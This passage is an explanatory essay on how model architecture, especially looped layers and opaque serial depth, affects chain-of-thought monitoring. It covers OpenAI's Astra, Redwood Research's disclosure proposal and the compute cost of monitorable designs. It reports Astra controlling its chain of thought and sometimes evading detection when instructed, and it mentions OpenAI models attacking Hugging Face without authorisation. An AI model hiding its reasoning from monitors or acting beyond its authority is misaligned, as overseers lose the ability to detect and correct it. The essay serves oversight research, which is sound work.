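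The first half is harder, because most of the readable designs exist only in models much smaller than the 27-billion-parameter reasoning models that Cooney and colleagues started from. They chose models of that kind because they found little evidence that earlier models trained to lie held the beliefs they denied. Someone would first have to build the readable designs large enough to hold a belief and conceal it.

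## OpenAI's looped GPT-6 Astra and what developers will pay for monitorability

No developer has had to decide whether to build a readable design at the size of a leading model, so there is no direct evidence of what one would give up for it. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 provides indirect evidence. According to press reports, OpenAI used an architecture that lets the model compute more before it writes anything, but limited the extra computation so that people could still follow the model's written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, although the cause is disputed.

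The dispute is about how much a model computes without writing it down, not how it stores concepts. Whether or not a model is looped, it could represent deception in one unit or spread it over thousands. Astra is therefore weak evidence about discrete and smooth codes, but it shows how a developer behaves when efficiency and monitoring conflict.

### Looped layers

In an ordinary transformer, a token's activation vector passes through each layer once. A looped transformer sends the vector through the same group of layers several times, with the same weights each time. If F is the function the group computes and h is the vector entering it, two loops compute F(F(h)) instead of F(h).

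Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, gives several examples of looped models. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model, runs its 22 layers twice, so each token goes through 44 layer applications although the model stores weights for only 22 layers. Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192 applications. Huginn, an experimental model, loops only its middle four layers and runs the two layers before them and the two after them once each. It performs 132 layer applications at 32 loops and 260 at 64.

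Looping mainly saves memory. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, so a developer saves computation only if looping makes the model better for the same amount of computation. Raschka cites a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, that tested this in mixture-of-experts models. The researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation, and added experts to restore the number of parameters. They estimated that the looped models needed 6.8–18% less training compute to reach the same prediction loss. The largest model had 54 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into vectors.

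### Opaque serial depth

In an ordinary transformer, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI developers, therefore argues that long chains of reasoning must pass through the text.

Suppose a task takes 300 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model can perform 60 steps in one run through its layers. The model needs five runs, so it has to write down at least four intermediate results. If looping doubles the steps per run to 120, the model needs only three runs and two written results, so a monitor has less to read.

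Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this called opaque serial depth, the longest chain of operations that a model can perform without passing through readable text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has made the definition more precise. It treats the model as a circuit of small operations, each of which combines two numbers into one, and counts the operations along the longest path that avoids text. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

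layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

where width is the number of entries in the activation vector, length is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms arise because a computer can add many numbers in pairs. Eight numbers become four sums, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of seven.

A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Running all its layers twice gives 10,320, and running them four times gives 20,640. Among open models with a readable chain of thought, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000. Passing activations instead of words from each token to the next would increase the depth far more, to about 5.2 million over 1,000 tokens.

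A few loops are therefore a much smaller change than abandoning written reasoning. But the depth of open models has grown slowly, and Redwood Research estimates that doubling it would equal years of growth.

The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high on this measure because it contains long chains of trivial operations, which Redwood Research considers a fault in the definition. The measure also doesn't account for training that makes the written reasoning less informative. But a developer can calculate it before training begins, when the design is easiest to change.

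### The dispute over Astra's depth

About two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the technique had improved the model's performance, but that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

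Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which OpenAI released in 2023. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but said the reasons were "not contingent on architecture changes". Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had helped write the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

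The reply did not confirm that Astra uses loops. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but points out that a model with more ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

It is also unclear how much a factor of two matters. A forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, cites an estimate from open-weight models that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning. At that rate, a model with twice the depth could complete tasks about six times as long this way. The post says that the experiments had several confounding factors and that repeated layers will probably help less than new ones. It also quotes the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who argues that a limit on depth provides real assurance only if the limit is very low.

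It is also unclear whether Pachocki's figure covers one token or a whole answer. In a memory-saving version of Huginn, early passes on one token can use the results of later passes on previous tokens. The chain of unread computation can then grow with the length of the answer, even though each token gets a fixed number of loops. Nothing published shows that Astra works this way, but a fuller disclosure could rule it out.

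Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worried that Astra's low depth might be a "dial" that OpenAI could easily turn up. He asked whether Astra would perform better with more loops, perhaps after a little further training, and whether the design would make it natural to add many more loops in later models. To make an ordinary transformer deeper, a developer has to train additional layers, which is slow and expensive.

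Huginn shows that such a dial is possible. Its developers varied the number of loops during training, and whoever runs the model can choose 8, 32 or 64. Performance on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, but performance on mathematics and programming kept improving.

Other looped models give less reason to expect very high loop counts. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only a small improvement and made training slower and less stable. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter looped model from July 2026, uses only two loops, according to the forum post, whose author relied partly on an AI-written summary of the literature. The larger models in *SMELT* also ran their repeated layers just twice. OpenAI would have little reason to add loops if they also bring little benefit at Astra's scale, but only OpenAI is in a position to know whether they do.

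### Whether looping made Astra harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. According to Astra's system card, a longer safety document, it controlled 60.9% of its chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra also sometimes avoided detection when researchers instructed it to.

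OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from weaker monitoring.

None of these findings shows that looping caused the decline. Raschka doubts that it contributed much, because more capable models generally write less. They make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer to correct in writing. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to achieve similar results, but few people would call Sol much harder to interpret for that reason. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, also attributed the decline to greater intelligence and not to changes in architecture.

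But looping could be partly why Astra is more capable without written reasoning, so the two explanations may overlap. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear and that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, gives some support to both sides. The researchers measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture improved performance without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. Architecture can therefore matter, but it is one of several causes, and the study does not establish how much looping contributed to Astra's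 decline. A direct test would train a looped model and an ordinary one on the same text until they predicted it equally well, then compare how well each performed without a chain of thought.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models which predict text better can also do more without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If general progress is the main cause, a developer could keep an ordinary architecture and still lose much of what the chain of thought reveals. Monitors that read activations would then become more valuable, and so would an architecture that made them more accurate.

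### Redwood Research's proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to disclose more about such choices. Its first request is that companies regularly report their models' opaque serial depth and have outside evaluators verify the figures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Redwood Research wants prototypes included partly because a company can abandon an unsuitable design more easily early on.

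Evaluators might not have to see the architecture to check a company's figures. They could interview employees, and the company could let employees tell them directly if any figures are false. A company could also give a model's depth as a multiple of a known open-weight model's depth, which would reveal less about the design.

Redwood Research also wants companies to publish evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and to let outside experts check the full results about every six months. The tests would include attempts to make a model hide its reasoning, because a model that is easy to monitor in ordinary use may be harder to monitor under that pressure.

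Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one of them is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research suggests that companies also disclose roughly how much of their research effort goes into these architectures.

These disclosures would answer most of Greenblatt's questions but would reveal some trade secrets. They would not show whether a model's internal concepts are readable. A company could report a low depth and still use an architecture whose activations cause every probe to give wrong results. To extend the proposal to internal codes, researchers would have to agree on a measure of readability, and the measures used so far, such as circuit size, the tightness of clusters and probe accuracy, can rank the same designs differently.

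By early December 2026, no developer appeared to have publicly adopted the proposal. OpenAI's November study partly meets the second request by providing evidence about how architecture affects monitorability, and draganover has asked other leading developers to publish similar results. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI also promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that the company did not explain how it would define that limit. Outsiders cannot check this promise until OpenAI specifies a number or a test for the limit.

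### Converting compute into delay

Developers compete on time, so it helps to express the cost of a monitorable design as a delay. Suppose the design needs m times as much compute as an ordinary one to reach the same capability. Suppose also that the developer's effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, grows by a factor of g each year. After t months it has grown by g^(t/12). The developer catches up when this equals m, so

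t = 12 ln(m) / ln(g)

With g = 10, a design that needs 6% more compute delays the developer by 12 × 0.058/2.303 ≈ 0.3 months, and one that needs 100 times as much compute delays it by 24 months.

The value of g is uncertain, so the table gives the delay for three values. Researchers reported the compute increases for reserved modules and sparse weights. The increases for avoiding loops are calculated from the savings in *SMELT*. A developer that gives up an 18% saving needs 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as much compute.

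| Choice | Compute multiple | Delay in months, g = 5 | g = 10 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a module for a dangerous subject | 1.06 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Avoid loops, smaller saving lost | 1.07 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Avoid loops, larger saving lost | 1.22 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Set nearly all weights to zero, lower estimate | 100 | 34 | 24 | 16 |
| Set nearly all weights to zero, higher estimate | 1,000 | 52 | 36 | 24 |

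The choice of g changes each delay by about a factor of two, but the delays differ much more between designs. For any of these values of g, the first three designs delay the developer by weeks, and sparse weights delay it by years. Faster growth shortens each delay, but it also makes a month's delay matter more, because rivals improve more in that time. The developer's disadvantage in effective compute is m at any growth rate.

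Kahn reports that studies have found savings of 50–90% from looping. If so, avoiding loops would take 2 to 10 times the compute and cause a delay of 3.6 to 12 months at g = 10, which would make looping much harder to give up. *SMELT* compared looped and ordinary models with about the same compute per token, parameters and memory, so its figures are a better guide to this decision. Neither set of figures comes from a model of Astra's size.

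The formula also assumes that m stays constant as models grow. The penalty for softmax linear units was greater in larger models until Anthropic added a normalisation step, and a design with a growing penalty would fall further behind each year. The formula leaves out running costs too. A developer pays for training once but for every answer the model gives, so a design that costs 6% more to run would raise the developer's expenses for as long as people use the model.

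### Anthropic's six-week delay

Developers sometimes accept delays of weeks for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. By the formula, six weeks equals a compute multiple of 1.30 at g = 10, or 1.20 and 1.48 at the other two values of g. This is more than the estimated compute penalty for reserved modules, similar to or greater than the penalty for avoiding loops, and far less than the penalty for sparse weights.

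The comparison probably exaggerates what Anthropic gave up, because its smaller-scale research continues during the delay. A postponement is also easier to reverse than an architecture, since Anthropic can begin training whenever it chooses, but a company cannot remove an unusual design from a large model it has already trained.

Anthropic did not spend the six-week delay on a more readable architecture. Its interpretability team has instead given more weight to monitors for the models it already has. The delay is evidence that one developer will give up something for safety while competing with others, but not that it would give up as much for readable internal codes, especially before anyone has shown that they help detect deception.

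### What would make developers pay

Some of the benefit of monitoring a model goes to its developer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, argues that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. Investigators also need that reasoning after something goes wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened. A developer that cannot explain such an incident will find it harder to prevent similar ones.

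Monitoring also costs money, and a readable design could save some of it. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in its external deployment for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost". If monitoring added 10% to the cost of running a model and a readable design halved that expense, the design would save money overall as long as it added less than 5% to the running cost.

Linear probes and similar small networks make it harder to credit this saving to a readable design, because they cost almost nothing to run. If a probe on an ordinary model can replace half the monitoring, the developer gets the 5% saving without changing the architecture. The readable design is then worth its cost only if it catches misbehaviour that the probe misses or produces fewer false alarms.

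Designs that also improve performance are the easiest to adopt. Developers chose mixtures of experts to save computation, and the units inside the experts appear to be easier to interpret than those in ordinary layers. Looping also saves computation, but it increases how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out for a monitor to read. A developer that considers only performance may therefore end up with a model that is either easier or harder to monitor, depending on which design is more efficient.

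Changing how models are trained may be another inexpensive option. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This stage needs no labels or monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose written reasoning had become less useful. If the method works on leading models, developers could recover some monitorability without giving up an efficient architecture. However, it acts on the written reasoning and does not make activations easier to read.

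Competition weakens all these incentives, because a developer that chooses a slower design bears the whole disadvantage but shares the benefit of safer AI with everyone else. Suppose two equally advanced companies could each gain a month by adding loops. If only one adds them, it moves a month ahead, but if both do, neither gains an advantage and both have models that are harder to monitor. Each company might prefer a rule that stopped both, but without one, each has a reason to add loops.

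People on both sides of the Astra dispute have asked for such rules. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, which he said would need careful technical specifications and political will. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls for widely mandated safety requirements that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and hopes developers will slow down voluntarily until those requirements exist. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on legal grounds in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

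A rule about loops would be relatively easy to write, because opaque serial depth is a number that regulators can limit and auditors can check. A rule requiring readable internal concepts would need a comparable test. The test would have to measure how well a monitor detects a behaviour such as deception in a given model, at a fixed rate of false alarms, when the monitor has not encountered that kind of deception before. Without such a test, a company could meet the rule with tidy labels that do little to help monitoring, and its competitors could not tell whether it had made the same sacrifice as they had.
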